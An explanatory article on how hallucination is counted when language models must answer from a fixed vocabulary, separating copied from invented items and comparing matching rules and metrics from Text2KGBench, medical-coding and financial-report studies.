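# Invented and copied items in structured model outputs: how hallucination is counted when only a fixed vocabulary is allowed

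## Tasks in which a model may answer only from a fixed set

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Much of this text, such as the fields of an invoice, the diagnoses in a hospital letter or the topic of a customer's complaint, goes to other programs rather than to a reader. Such text is called structured output. It is usually written in JSON, a format that pairs each value with a named key, and the developer normally supplies a schema that specifies the keys and the type of each value. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) require the output to conform to the schema and its values to agree with the source text.

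Developers often limit a model's answer to a fixed list of values, called an enum. For example, a weather program may accept only F or C as the unit of temperature. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* describes a model that returns a value outside the list as "hallucinating an invalid enum value", though it is debatable whether "hallucinating" is the right word.

The *source text* is the passage that the model has to analyse. It excludes the instructions, the list of permitted values and any worked examples in the prompt. The *allowed vocabulary* is the fixed set from which the model must choose its answers. An *item* is a single label, code, relation or name in an answer, and an *outside item* is one that is not in the allowed vocabulary.

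*LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the difficulty. A company's annual report gives net cash as SEK 27.1 bn, "largely driven by investing activities". The model has to turn the sentence into triplets of subject, relation and object. An ontology, a formal list of the concepts and relations of a domain, permits only two relations, reports_metric and has_value. The model answers (Net cash, driven_by, investing activities), which uses a relation that the ontology does not permit.

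An accountant would find nothing wrong with that. The relation stands in the sentence, almost letter for letter. But driven_by is not one of the two permitted relations, and a database built for those two has nowhere to put it. A correct answer would contain (Net cash, has_value, SEK 27.1 bn) and leave the investing activities out, since neither permitted relation can express what the sentence tells about them. (Wesslund and colleagues use the triplet to illustrate a definition; they do not present it as a logged answer.)

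### Why a generative model can leave the set

Older systems for this kind of work could not produce a label outside the fixed set. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, compared the older and newer designs on sorting messages between eBay buyers and sellers into 112 topics. Their classifier converts a message into a list of numbers h and then computes a score for each topic, σ(Wᵢ·h), where Wᵢ holds the weights for topic i and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier can pick the wrong topic, but it cannot invent one because it computes scores only for the 112 topics in the set.

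A generative model spells the topic out. The probability of an answer Y to a message X is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}, X)

At every step the model chooses from its whole stock of tokens, some 130,000 in Kasliwal and Singh's models. Nothing prevents it from writing "shipping" and then "issue", although the taxonomy has no topic shipping-issue. This was one of the most frequent outside labels in their test. For a single item and an allowed vocabulary V, the chance of an outside item is

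P(outside | X) = 1 − Σ P(v | X), summed over all v in V.

The probability of an answer outside the permitted set V is zero by construction for a classifier that picks one label from V. For a generative model, it is zero only if all the probability lies on permitted strings, which training can approach but not guarantee. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt makes them more likely but does not rule out other answers. Ruling those out requires constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would lead outside V.

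Some of the probability that a model places outside the fixed set goes to answers that have the right meaning but different wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include a puddle and a coffee cup, and only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, so a person picks it. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and "bathtub", which is not an option, is a far more likely string than "whirlpool bath".

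How often a model answers outside the allowed set depends heavily on the set-up. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, recast classification as text generation and noted that a model might answer "hamburger" when the only labels were "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". The paper counted any such answer as wrong, but its trained models never produced one. Kasliwal and Singh also trained their models on the task and found labels from outside the set in 0.11% to 0.26% of test messages. General-purpose models without such training can do much worse. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three of them for medical codes, and between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes they returned did not exist. Besides training, these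 experiments also differ in where the model has to find the allowed vocabulary.

### Listed, remembered, or the text itself

In the net cash example, the vocabulary is in the prompt. *Text2KGBench* (Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built on this pattern. The model receives an ontology, a worked example and a sentence, and has to extract the facts in the sentence using the ontology's relations. The 29 ontologies have between 7 and 68 relations each, few enough to list in a prompt, so a model that uses a relation outside the set does so even though it was given the full list.

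Other vocabularies are too long to list. SNOMED CT, a medical terminology, gives every concept a numeric identifier. Born and colleagues' collection of 272 hospital discharge summaries alone uses 6,271 different concepts, while OpenAI's feature accepts at most 1,000 enum values in a schema. Unless the developer adds a search step, the model has to recall the identifiers from training. Similarly, a model that writes a program has to name packages that exist in a public registry, usually from memory alone.

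The source text offers little help when a model must recall codes from memory. A discharge summary may contain the word "hypertension" but almost never its SNOMED CT number, so a false number is almost always an invented item, found in neither the text nor the vocabulary. Giving the model a list of candidates changes the task from recall to selection. When Born and colleagues first looked up five candidate concepts for each medical term and then had the model choose among them, GPT-5.2 produced no non-existent codes, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one each, though accuracy suffered. When the same models worked from memory, more than a tenth of their codes did not exist. The rate of outside items under recall is thus a poor guide to the rate when a model chooses from a list, and vice versa.

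In span extraction, the closed set is the source text, and every answer must be a stretch of it. Born and colleagues use span extraction for the step before coding. The model gives a term and its position among the repetitions, so ("hypertension", 3) means the third "hypertension" in the note, and a program then searches the note for the string. Any string that occurs in the note is a permitted answer, so the model cannot have copied an outside item from the note. Sorting the outside items into copied and invented ones will therefore put all of them under "invented", regardless of the model or the cause of its errors.

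A single answer can combine these arrangements. Wesslund and colleagues check each triplet's relation against the ontology and its subject and object against the sentence. In another of their examples, (Net cash, has_value, SEK 27.2 bn), the ontology permits the relation, but the amount is off by SEK 0.1 bn and isn't in the sentence. A figure for outside items in triplets is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three slots it covers.

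### Whether driven_by is a hallucination

The term "hallucination" came to structured output from research on free text. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define it as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they call the most inclusive and standard definition. They distinguish two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their example is a summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which may be true but does not appear in the article.

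These two terms developed in research on summarization. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports that more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries examined contained hallucinations of one type or the other, and that over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still repeats the two definitions.

Neither of them fits driven_by. The relation does not contradict the sentence about net cash, and a reader can easily verify it there, so it is faithful to the source text. However, it is not on the list of two allowed relations, and summarizing a news article involves no such list. The list could be considered part of the source, since Ji and colleagues let the meaning of "source" vary with the task. For a summary it is the article, and for a dialogue system it includes the earlier conversation. But every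 output in their table of examples is running text, and the table doesn't show how to treat an item that the passage supports but the list forbids.

Researchers have counted hallucinations in different ways, sometimes within one paper. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues' definition and then count a relation as hallucinated whenever the ontology lacks it, which includes driven_by. But when describing the task, they refer to relations "not mentioned in the sentence and the ontology". On the most natural reading, a relation must be missing from both, so driven_by would not count.

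Later taxonomies are broader. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, include "instruction inconsistency". Their example is a model that is asked to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and instead replies that the capital is Paris. driven_by would fit here, as a failure to follow the instruction to use only two relations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, have a similar category for outputs that miss task requirements such as format or length. But a relation with no basis in the sentence would fall into the same category, so these schemes count driven_by as a hallucination without distinguishing it from an unsupported relation.

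The HalluLens benchmark redefines "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination in a way that comes closer to the distinction between listed and remembered vocabularies. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), HalluLens calls a hallucination intrinsic if it lacks support in the information provided when the model answers, and extrinsic if it lacks support in the knowledge the model should have from training. A non-existent medical code is then extrinsic. driven_by is still hard to classify, because the prompt provides both the sentence and the list, and only one of them supports it.

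*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes the most useful suggestion, which is that every evaluation should state the reference "world" against which it judges an output. For example, driven_by is correct if the reference is the sentence, but an error if the reference is the list of relations. Arguing over the word "hallucination" will not settle which reference to use, but a structured answer does not require a choice, because a program can check it against both and record the two results separately.

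### Wrong items inside the set, and missing ones

An answer can stay within the allowed vocabulary and still be wrong. For example, the triple (investing activities, has_value, SEK 27.1 bn) would be false even though its relation is permitted. In medical coding, Born and colleagues call a real code for the wrong concept an alignment error and distinguish it from a code that does not exist. Their results for one experiment, in which the model received the exact location of every term and only had to supply the code, allow a full breakdown. The middle column is the remainder after the other two.

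| Model | Right code | Existing code, but wrong | Non-existent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |

Wrong codes from inside the set are two to four times as common as codes from outside it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by less than a percentage point in non-existent codes but by more than fifteen points in correct ones, so the rate of non-existent codes is a poor guide to accuracy here. The middle column probably overstates the errors somewhat, because Born and colleagues annotated the test set partly with their own company's software, which they admit favours that software, and because a code slightly broader than the expected one counts as wrong.

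Outputs can also follow a much looser schema and still contain wrong values. Singh and colleagues found near-perfect conformity to the schema across 21 models, but the best model got only 83.0% of values exactly right on text. One model returned "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", and the answer passed every validator.

An answer can be true and on the allowed list but still be a mistake, because the text does not support it. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) discusses models that label texts about public figures. If the text gives no hint of a person's occupation, the correct label is cannot_determine, but a model that recognizes an actor's name may answer "actor". Checking the answer against the allowed vocabulary cannot catch this error, because "actor" is on the list.

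Some evaluators count answers from outside the fixed set separately from other errors. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) does this for a task in which models sort security threats into the six categories of a scheme called STRIDE. It classes answers that use any other term, such as the name of an interface, as "label-space violations" and counts them separately from ordinary misclassifications and from answers that break off before giving a label.

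If a model leaves out (Net cash, has_value, SEK 27.1 bn), the output contains nothing to compare with the list or the sentence, and only a reference answer can reveal the omission. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) records missing keys and missing values separately from wrong values, and penalizes a missing one twice as heavily as an extra key. Xu and colleagues list omission as a type of hallucination, but this does not help in counting outside items, because a rate per item produced cannot include items the model never produced. A cautious model can also lower its count of outside items by answering less. A model that returns nothing has no outside items, so a measure of completeness is needed to expose the problem. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues, for example, give an empty answer a recall of zero.

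## Two tests and four kinds of item: definitions and rates

The relation driven_by occurs in the sentence about net cash but is not on the list of permitted relations. To record both facts, an evaluator can run two yes-or-no tests on every item. An item passes the vocabulary test if it is in the allowed vocabulary, V, and passes the text test if it occurs in the source text, S. All four combinations of results are possible, so there are four kinds of item.

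| | Occurs in S | Does not occur in S |
|---|---|---|
| In V | Allowed item, in the text (director) | Allowed item, not in the text (has_value) |
| Not in V | Copied item (driven_by) | Invented item (financed_by) |

Three of the examples are answers to the net cash sentence, though financed_by is made up. The fourth, director, comes from the benchmark of Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues. One of its sentences, about the cartoon *The Gallopin Gaucho*, mentions "co-directors Walt Disney and Ub Iwerks", and the ontology has a relation called director. Whether an item "occurs" in a text depends on the matching rule. The rule here ignores underscores and accepts part of a word, so driven_by matches "driven by" and director matches "co-directors".

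For items in V, the text test doesn't show whether an item is correct. The relation has_value is right for the net cash figure, although the words "has value" don't appear in the text. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B, an open model, the sentence "American Born Chinese is a graphic novel by Gene Luen Yang". It returned narrative_location(American Born Chinese, San Francisco), with the relation written first. They class this as an error in the object, so the relation was evidently on the list. Like has_value, narrative_location is absent from the text, but here nothing in the sentence supports the triple. The text test is therefore useful mainly for items that have already failed the vocabulary test.

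### Rates and shares

Let N be the number of items a model produces, c the number of copied items and i the number of invented ones. Then

outside rate = (c + i) / N

copied rate = c / N

invented rate = i / N

invented share = i / (c + i)

The copied share of the outside items is 1 minus the invented share. If a model has no outside items, the invented share is undefined because the formula divides by zero, so its cell in a results table should be empty rather than 0%.

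The following comparison is made up. Three models produce 200 items each.

| Model | Copied | Invented | Outside rate | Copied rate | Invented rate | Invented share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | 10% | 8% | 2% | 20% |
| B | 4 | 16 | 10% | 2% | 8% | 80% |
| C | 30 | 50 | 40% | 15% | 25% | 62.5% |

The outside rate alone does not distinguish A from B, although B invents four times as many items. C is clearly worse than both, but whether it copies more than A depends on the denominator. Copied items make up 15% of all C's items, against 8% of A's, but only 37.5% of C's outside items, against 80% of A's. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons can mislead readers.

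The rates are the right figures for estimating how many errors of each kind a batch of documents will contain. The invented share describes only the mix of errors, so it can rise even as the model improves. If a new version of A produced 2 copied and 3 invented items, it would make fewer errors of both kinds, but its invented share would rise from 20% to 60%.

A share is also based on less data than a rate. Model A has 200 items, but only 20 are outside items. The Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives A's invented share a 95% interval of about 8% to 42%, if the items are independent. B's interval is 58% to 92%, so the two models differ. If each model had only five outside items and their shares stayed the same, the intervals would overlap.

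### How Text2KGBench scores a triple

Few published evaluations report copied and invented items separately, and one widely used set of metrics mixes the two tests. Text2KGBench, the benchmark of Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues, has three hallucination metrics, one for each part of a triple:

subject hallucination (SH) = triples whose subject is in neither the sentence nor the ontology's list of concepts / all triples

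object hallucination (OH) = the same, for the object

relation hallucination (RH) = triples whose relation is not in the ontology / all triples

A copied subject or object thus counts as faithful because it occurs in the sentence, but a copied relation counts as hallucinated. SH and OH are in effect invented rates, with the concept list as the vocabulary, while RH is an outside rate. The benchmark also reports ontology conformance (OC), the proportion of triples whose relation is in the ontology, which equals 1 − RH.

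Entities need a different rule from relations because the ontology doesn't list them all. An ontology of films lists concepts such as film and human, but not every film ever made, so the task requires the model to copy a film's name from the sentence. The model doesn't need to copy relations because it has a complete list of them.

The rates for subjects, relations and objects are not directly comparable, because relations faced a stricter test. On the larger of the benchmark's two datasets, Vicuna-13B averaged 0.17 for each of the three. If relations could also have passed by occurring in the sentence, their rate would have stayed the same or fallen. For *The Gallopin Gaucho*, for example, the model wrote "directed" where the ontology has "director", so the relation failed. The same word would have passed as a subject, because the rule for entities first reduces words to their stems, and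 the stem "direct" is part of "co-directors" in the sentence.

The rule for entities is also lenient. "Human" is a concept in the film ontology, so a triple with "human" as its subject passes even if the sentence mentions no person. Wesslund and colleagues adopted the metrics for financial reports and, to fix this, required subjects and objects to match the passage. They kept the rule for relations, however, and present RH as a measure of faithfulness to the text even though its calculation doesn't use the text.

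In *Text2KGBench-LettrIA*, a revised version of the benchmark, Plu, Moreno Escobar and colleagues apply only the vocabulary test. They define a hallucination as a type, property or relation that the ontology lacks, and report a separate rate for each. This is consistent, since all three are outside rates, but none of them shows whether a model picked up stray words from the sentence or made relations up.

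That distinction would have helped to explain a high hallucination rate in a recent evaluation. Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text*, ran their own extraction system on Text2KGBench with the original metrics. On sentences about space travel, it had the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of the five systems they compared, at 0.76. Yet its relation hallucination rate was 0.21, against 0.10 and 0.07 for the two older models with published figures. Tiwari and colleagues blame the benchmark, because they found failures where the sentence expressed a relation missing from the ontology and the scoring marked a valid extraction as a hallucination. They may well be right, but they do not say how many of the failures were of this kind, and RH cannot show it. A copied rate would give much of the answer, though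 it would miss valid relations that the model had put in its own words.

Metrics with the same name may also be defined differently. In the musical works domain, the same system had a subject hallucination rate of 0.54, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to exact matching of the subject's type against fine-grained classes such as Album and Single. The 2023 definition involves checking whether the subject itself appears in the sentence or among the concepts, without matching its type.

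### Scoring against a reference graph

Other evaluators use neither test and instead compare the output with a reference graph, a set of triples treated as the correct answer for the text. In *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Construction*, Ghanem and Cruz (2025) look for the minimal series of edits that turns one graph into the other. They count an entity or relation found only in the output as a hallucination, and one found only in the reference as an omission.

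To calculate the rate, they pair the edges of the two graphs, where an edge is one relation between two entities. A predicted edge without a partner in the reference counts as hallucinated, and the rate is h / n, where h is the number of hallucinated edges and n is the number of pairs. The n pairs include reference edges that the model missed, which makes a model that leaves facts out look more truthful. For example, one hallucinated edge in four pairs gives a rate of 25%, but if the model also misses four more facts, the rate drops to 12.5%.

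A third test is whether an item is absent from the reference, and its result can differ from those of both other tests. For the British company Mitie, the reference contains (Mitie, inception, 1987), and the model produced (Mitie, founded in, 1987). On a strict reading of the definition, "founded in" is a hallucination because the reference has no such relation. But the prompt contained no list of relations, so the model broke no rule by using it. The score does not depend on whether the words "founded in" occurred in the source text.

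Ghanem and Cruz recognize that synonyms are a problem. They add a second metric, which treats two graphs as matching if their similarity exceeds 95% on BERTScore, a measure that compares texts through a language model's internal representations. The Mitie graphs count as a match at 95.95%, even though the reference gives Bristol as the headquarters and the model gave it as the place of foundation. The model also left out the London Stock Exchange and added a country. The second metric can therefore count graphs as matching when they differ in facts as well as wording.

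Annotators also miss facts. Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024), in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, compare two annotations of the same documents. DocRED, the older one, has an average of 12.5 triples per training document, and its revision, Re-DocRED, has 28.1. A model trained on DocRED had a precision (the proportion of extracted triples that count as correct) of 67.5% on DocRED's test documents and 94.9% on Re-DocRED's. Rogulsky and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that many of the model's triples were true but missing from the older annotation. If every triple absent from the reference counted as a hallucination, almost a third of the model's output would be hallucinated on DocRED and about a twentieth on Re-DocRED.

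The reference can also contain items that the text lacks. In *OSKGC*, Wang and Iwaihara checked the triples of WebNLG, a dataset that Ghanem and Cruz also use. One sentence gives the language spoken in Indiana as American English, but the reference has "English Americans", an ethnic group. A model that correctly copies "American English" is marked wrong. Another reference includes the alternative name "Astérix" for a comic character, which fails the text test because the sentence gives only "Asterix".

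Reference graphs are still needed to reveal omissions, and they are the best way to detect allowed relations between the wrong entities. But a triple may be missing from a reference because the model made a mistake, the annotators left it out, or the two worded it differently, so its absence is poor evidence that the model invented anything.

Rogulsky and colleagues study texts that a model writes from given triples, and they call any fact in the text that is missing from the triples a hallucination. For example, a model asked to express that Ted lives in New York might add the city's population. They then trained extraction models on texts with such unannotated facts, and separated the facts by whether their relations were in the schema. Extra facts with relations from the schema lowered recall from 93.0% to 73.9% in one experiment on single sentences, while those with relations outside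 the schema had minimal effect. A single hallucination rate for the training data would not have distinguished the two kinds.

### When the outside rate is enough

Copied and invented items should be counted separately because only copied items can be traced to the text. Both break the instruction to use only V. But when an item is copied, as with "driven by", someone reviewing the rejected triples can find the phrase in the annual report, see which fact the triple expresses, and decide whether the ontology needs another relation. For an invented item such as financed_by, the reviewer has no phrase in the sentence to start from.

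The link is only a matching string, though, and an item that has one can still be wrong. Vicuna-13B returned award_received(Aparajito, Venice Film Festival) for a sentence about a film that won several awards at that festival. The sentence mentions the festival, but the festival is not an award. An invented item can also be a fair paraphrase. If a text states that a company "was set up in 1987", the relation founded_in is accurate even though it fails the text test.

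The main objection to the split is that it makes no difference to the program that receives the output, which can store neither driven_by nor financed_by. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) describes a medical billing system that works on this principle. The system assigns codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and puts every proposed code through five checks. The first is whether the code exists in the official codebook, the second is whether the patient's record contains evidence for it, and the others deal with negation, timing and conflicts between codes. A code that is not in the codebook fails at once, whatever the record contains.

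Yu distinguishes only two errors. A Type I hallucination is a code that does not exist, and a Type II hallucination is an existing code for a condition the patient does not have. The Type I rate is the share of proposed codes that are not in the codebook, which is the same as the outside rate. An obsolete code copied from an old note would count the same as one the model made up. This is right for billing, since the hospital cannot use either code.

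The objection holds wherever a program discards or regenerates every outside item and nobody examines the rejects. Each rejection then does the same harm, and the outside rate measures the total harm. The objection also holds for numeric medical codes, where the invented share will be close to 100% for every model, so reporting it adds nothing.

The outside rate alone is not enough for someone who wants to know why items fall outside V or what to do about them. Tiwari and colleagues needed to know whether their system was making up relations or the ontology was too small, and an outside rate of 0.21 is compatible with both. Evaluators do not have to choose between the outside rate and the separate copied and invented rates, because the outside rate is their sum. A paper that reports N, c and i gives both database operators and model developers what they need.

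### Per item, per distinct item or per response

All the rates so far use the total number of items as the denominator, counting every repetition. An evaluator can also count each distinct item once, or count the responses that contain at least one outside item. These methods can give very different figures for the same output.

The made-up model A produced 200 items, of which 16 were copied and 4 were invented. If all 16 copied items are the relation driven_by, the 4 invented ones are all different, and the 180 allowed items use 15 different relations, A has produced 20 distinct items, 5 of them outside V. Its outside rate is 10% per item and 25% per distinct item. Its invented share rises from 20% per item to 80% per distinct item, because driven_by now counts once instead of 16 times.

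Rates per distinct item tend to be higher than rates per item, because a model often repeats allowed items while its outside items can differ each time. In the medical coding tests of Born and colleagues, GPT-5.2 in one set-up and Claude Opus 4.6 in another each had a rate of 13.61% non-existent codes when every code was counted, but 28.31% and 42.21% respectively when each distinct code was counted once. The rate per item better indicates how much of a database will be wrong. The rate per distinct item is more useful to a developer who plans to map each outside item to an allowed one by hand, because a relation that occurs 16 times needs only one decision.

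A rate per response matters when one bad item causes a program to reject the whole answer. Kasliwal and Singh's 0.11% to 0.26% for customer messages is a rate of this type. If every item has the same chance r of falling outside V, independently of the others, then a response with k items contains at least one outside item with probability

1 − (1 − r)^k

With r = 10%, this is 34% for responses of 4 items and 88% for responses of 20. Longer responses therefore have a much higher rate per response even if the model is no less reliable on each item. In practice errors often cluster, and the rate per response depends on how much they do. If model A's 200 items came in 50 responses of 4 items each, the rate could be anywhere from 10%, if its 20 outside items filled 5 responses, to 40%, if they were spread over 20. Ghanem and Cruz used a rate per graph in earlier work but switched to counting edges,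 because a graph with one hallucination had counted the same as a graph with many.

Evaluators who work with several texts or ontologies must also choose between pooling the items and averaging the rates. Wesslund and colleagues pool all triples from a report. If they averaged the passages' rates instead, a passage whose only triple is bad would score 100% and count as much as a passage with ten good triples. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues average the rates across ontologies. Their culture ontology has less than 4% of the sentences in its dataset but a tenth of the weight in the average, and its relation hallucination rate, 0.41, is the highest of the ten. Weighting the ontologies by sentence count would lower Vicuna-13B's average from 0.17 to roughly 0.14.

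A pooled rate can also hide differences between kinds of item. Plu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, went outside the ontology for 3% of types, 12% of relations between entities and 47% of properties, which link an entity to a value such as a date. A pooled rate for this model would depend mostly on how many dates and numbers the texts contained.

Finally, some responses are too malformed for a program to extract any items. Ghanem and Cruz had replaced such responses with an empty list, but later concluded that this underestimated hallucinations. The proportion of usable responses should therefore be reported alongside the hallucination rate. Plu and colleagues report a relation hallucination rate of zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 57% of its outputs were valid, so the rate may cover little more than half of its answers.

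## Borderline cases: when an item counts as copied

The item driven_by counts as copied if the rule ignores underscores. With an exact string search of the net cash sentence, it counts as invented, because the sentence has a space where the item has an underscore.

### What each matching rule gets wrong

The table below applies four rules to five items. SEK 27.2 bn is Wesslund and colleagues' example of a wrong amount. The relation labels Killing, Shoot and Day come from older models and appear in *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2023). Only Shoot is shown with its own sentence, and the words beside Killing and Day come from other sentences in the same dataset.

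| Item | Words in the text | Exact string | Case, spaces and underscores ignored | Word stems | 80% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| driven_by | driven by | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Killing | killed | no | no | yes | no |
| Shoot | shot | no | no | no | yes |
| Day | Friday | no | yes | yes | yes |
| SEK 27.2 bn | SEK 27.1 bn | no | no | no | yes |

Similarity here is twice the number of characters the item shares, in order, with the closest stretch of text, divided by the combined length of the item and that stretch. A human reader would probably call the first three items copied and the last two not, but none of the four rules gives that result.

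Exact matching rarely counts an item as copied when the text lacks it, but it counts any item whose form has changed as invented. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extraction from court judgments, describes a common remedy, in which a program looks for each legal reference by several methods in succession. The program first converts the reference and the judgment to lowercase and deletes everything except letters and digits. It can also compare document identifiers, or only the number and year of the reference.

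Each step introduces a new kind of error. Deleting spaces can create words that nobody wrote. For example, "a known error" becomes "aknownerror", which contains "owner". Matching on number and year alone would accept a made-up Decree 12 of 2015 if the judgment cites a Regulation 12 of 2015.

Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues stem subjects and objects, which matches "America" with "Americans" but doesn't match irregular verb forms such as "shoot" and "shot", or abbreviations with their full names. In one case from their error analysis, a model wrote "North Atlantic Treaty Organization" where the sentence had "NATO", and the metric wrongly counted this as a hallucination. Their rule also accepts parts of words, which causes false matches. For example, one of Wadhwa and colleagues' sentences is about an ambassador who displayed photographs of a jet's fuselage on Friday. The labels "Day" and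 "Age", both on Wadhwa and colleagues' list, would count as copied because they appear inside "Friday" and "fuselage". Matching only whole words would prevent this.

A similarity threshold tolerates small changes of any kind. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) uses one because models sometimes alter the passages they copy. An output matches if the number of changed tokens is at most 15% of its length and no more than ten. An output therefore needs at least seven tokens before the rule allows one change, so for a two-word relation the rule is no more lenient than a search that ignores case.

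The choice of threshold also changes the results. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) describes a system that extracts triples from papers and gives a supporting quotation for each triple. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 70% reduced the share of quotations counted as hallucinated from 7.74% to 6.14%, a drop of about a fifth for the same outputs.

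Embedding-based matching compares meanings instead of characters. A model converts each string into a list of numbers, and a program measures how close the two lists are. This handles synonyms well. In Ghanem and Cruz's graph comparisons, a triple with "plays for" scored 96.71% against a reference with "member of sports team", above their 95% threshold.

The typical error is to accept an item on the same subject that differs in an important detail. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) found that two of the 24 models they tested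 rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because the strings look alike. Similarity scores can also miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences that differ only in the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

Embeddings are therefore a poor way to check the amounts in an annual report. They may do better on relation labels, which rarely contain numbers, but they could still match "owns" with "does not own".

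The remaining option is to have a language model judge whether the item is in the text. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) compared this with embeddings on HaluEval, a set of correct answers and realistic ChatGPT-written errors. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of the errors, the embedding method also flagged every correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, wrongly flagged only 7% of the correct answers but caught just 67% of the errors. At that same detection rate, the embedding method would have flagged about 78% of the correct answers. The test used whole answers rather than single labels, so the percentages may not carry over. But a judge that misses a third of the errors will make a model look more faithful than it is.

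### Subjects in financial reports: 65.2% or 1.6%

The largest effect of a matching rule appears in the study by Wesslund and colleagues, who had no reference answers for their annual reports. They used all of Volvo's report for 2024 and the first quarter of the 2022/2023 report of Elekta, a medical technology company. They split the text into non-overlapping five-sentence passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick received each passage with the complete ontology and some worked examples, and had to return triplets in JSON.

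Wesslund and colleagues used either a manual or an induced ontology. They wrote the manual one from Volvo's report alone and used it for both companies. For the induced one, Gemini 2.5 Flash went through a report passage by passage and proposed any entity types and relations still needed to describe it. Each report got its own induced ontology, which then governed the extraction.

To check subjects and objects, a program first searched the passage for the exact string. With Gemini, the Volvo report and the manual ontology, 65.2% of subjects and 22.5% of objects failed. Wesslund and colleagues checked the failures and found that in the vast majority the model had the right entity in a different form. They then passed the failures to a model judge, which decided whether each entity was present in the passage despite the difference in wording. This cut the failure rates to 1.6% for subjects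 and 0.24% for objects.

They attribute the high rate among subjects to coreference. Where a report uses "it" or omits the subject, the model writes the company's name, which an exact search cannot find. Objects are more often amounts and dates, which the model can copy exactly.

This is plausible, and the strict figures are clearly far too high, but it is less clear that 1.6% is right. Wesslund and colleagues checked ten of the judge's decisions by hand and found them all correct, which by the Wilson method is compatible with an accuracy as low as 72%. The judge cleared subjects in 63.6% of all triplets, so if 28% of those clearances were wrong, the true rate would be about 19%. The judge also rejected only about 2% of the cases it saw, so a random sample of ten most likely contained no rejections. The check therefore gives almost no information about wrongful rejections.

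The judge may also have applied a different definition. Wesslund and colleagues give (The Group, reports_metric, Net cash) as an example of a hallucinated subject because "The Group" is not in the passage, although a reader could infer it. A judge that accepts inferred subjects would not count it as hallucinated. If the company's name appears only in an earlier passage, the judge has to guess because it has no text to check the subject against.

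The results for all eight combinations, with the judge, were as follows.

| Report and ontology | Model | Relation outside ontology | Subject not in text | Object not in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo, manual | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.6% | 0.24% |
| Volvo, manual | Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Volvo, induced | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Volvo, induced | Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 1.2% | 0.54% |
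| Elekta, manual | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.9% | 0.34% |
| Elekta, manual | Llama 4 Maverick | 10.6% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Elekta, induced | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Elekta, induced | Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 1.5% | 0.28% |

The relation column comes from an exact comparison with the ontology, without the judge. Llama's relations were outside the manual ontology in 7.3% of triplets for Volvo and 10.6% for Elekta, a company the ontology was not written for. With the induced ontologies, both figures fell to zero.

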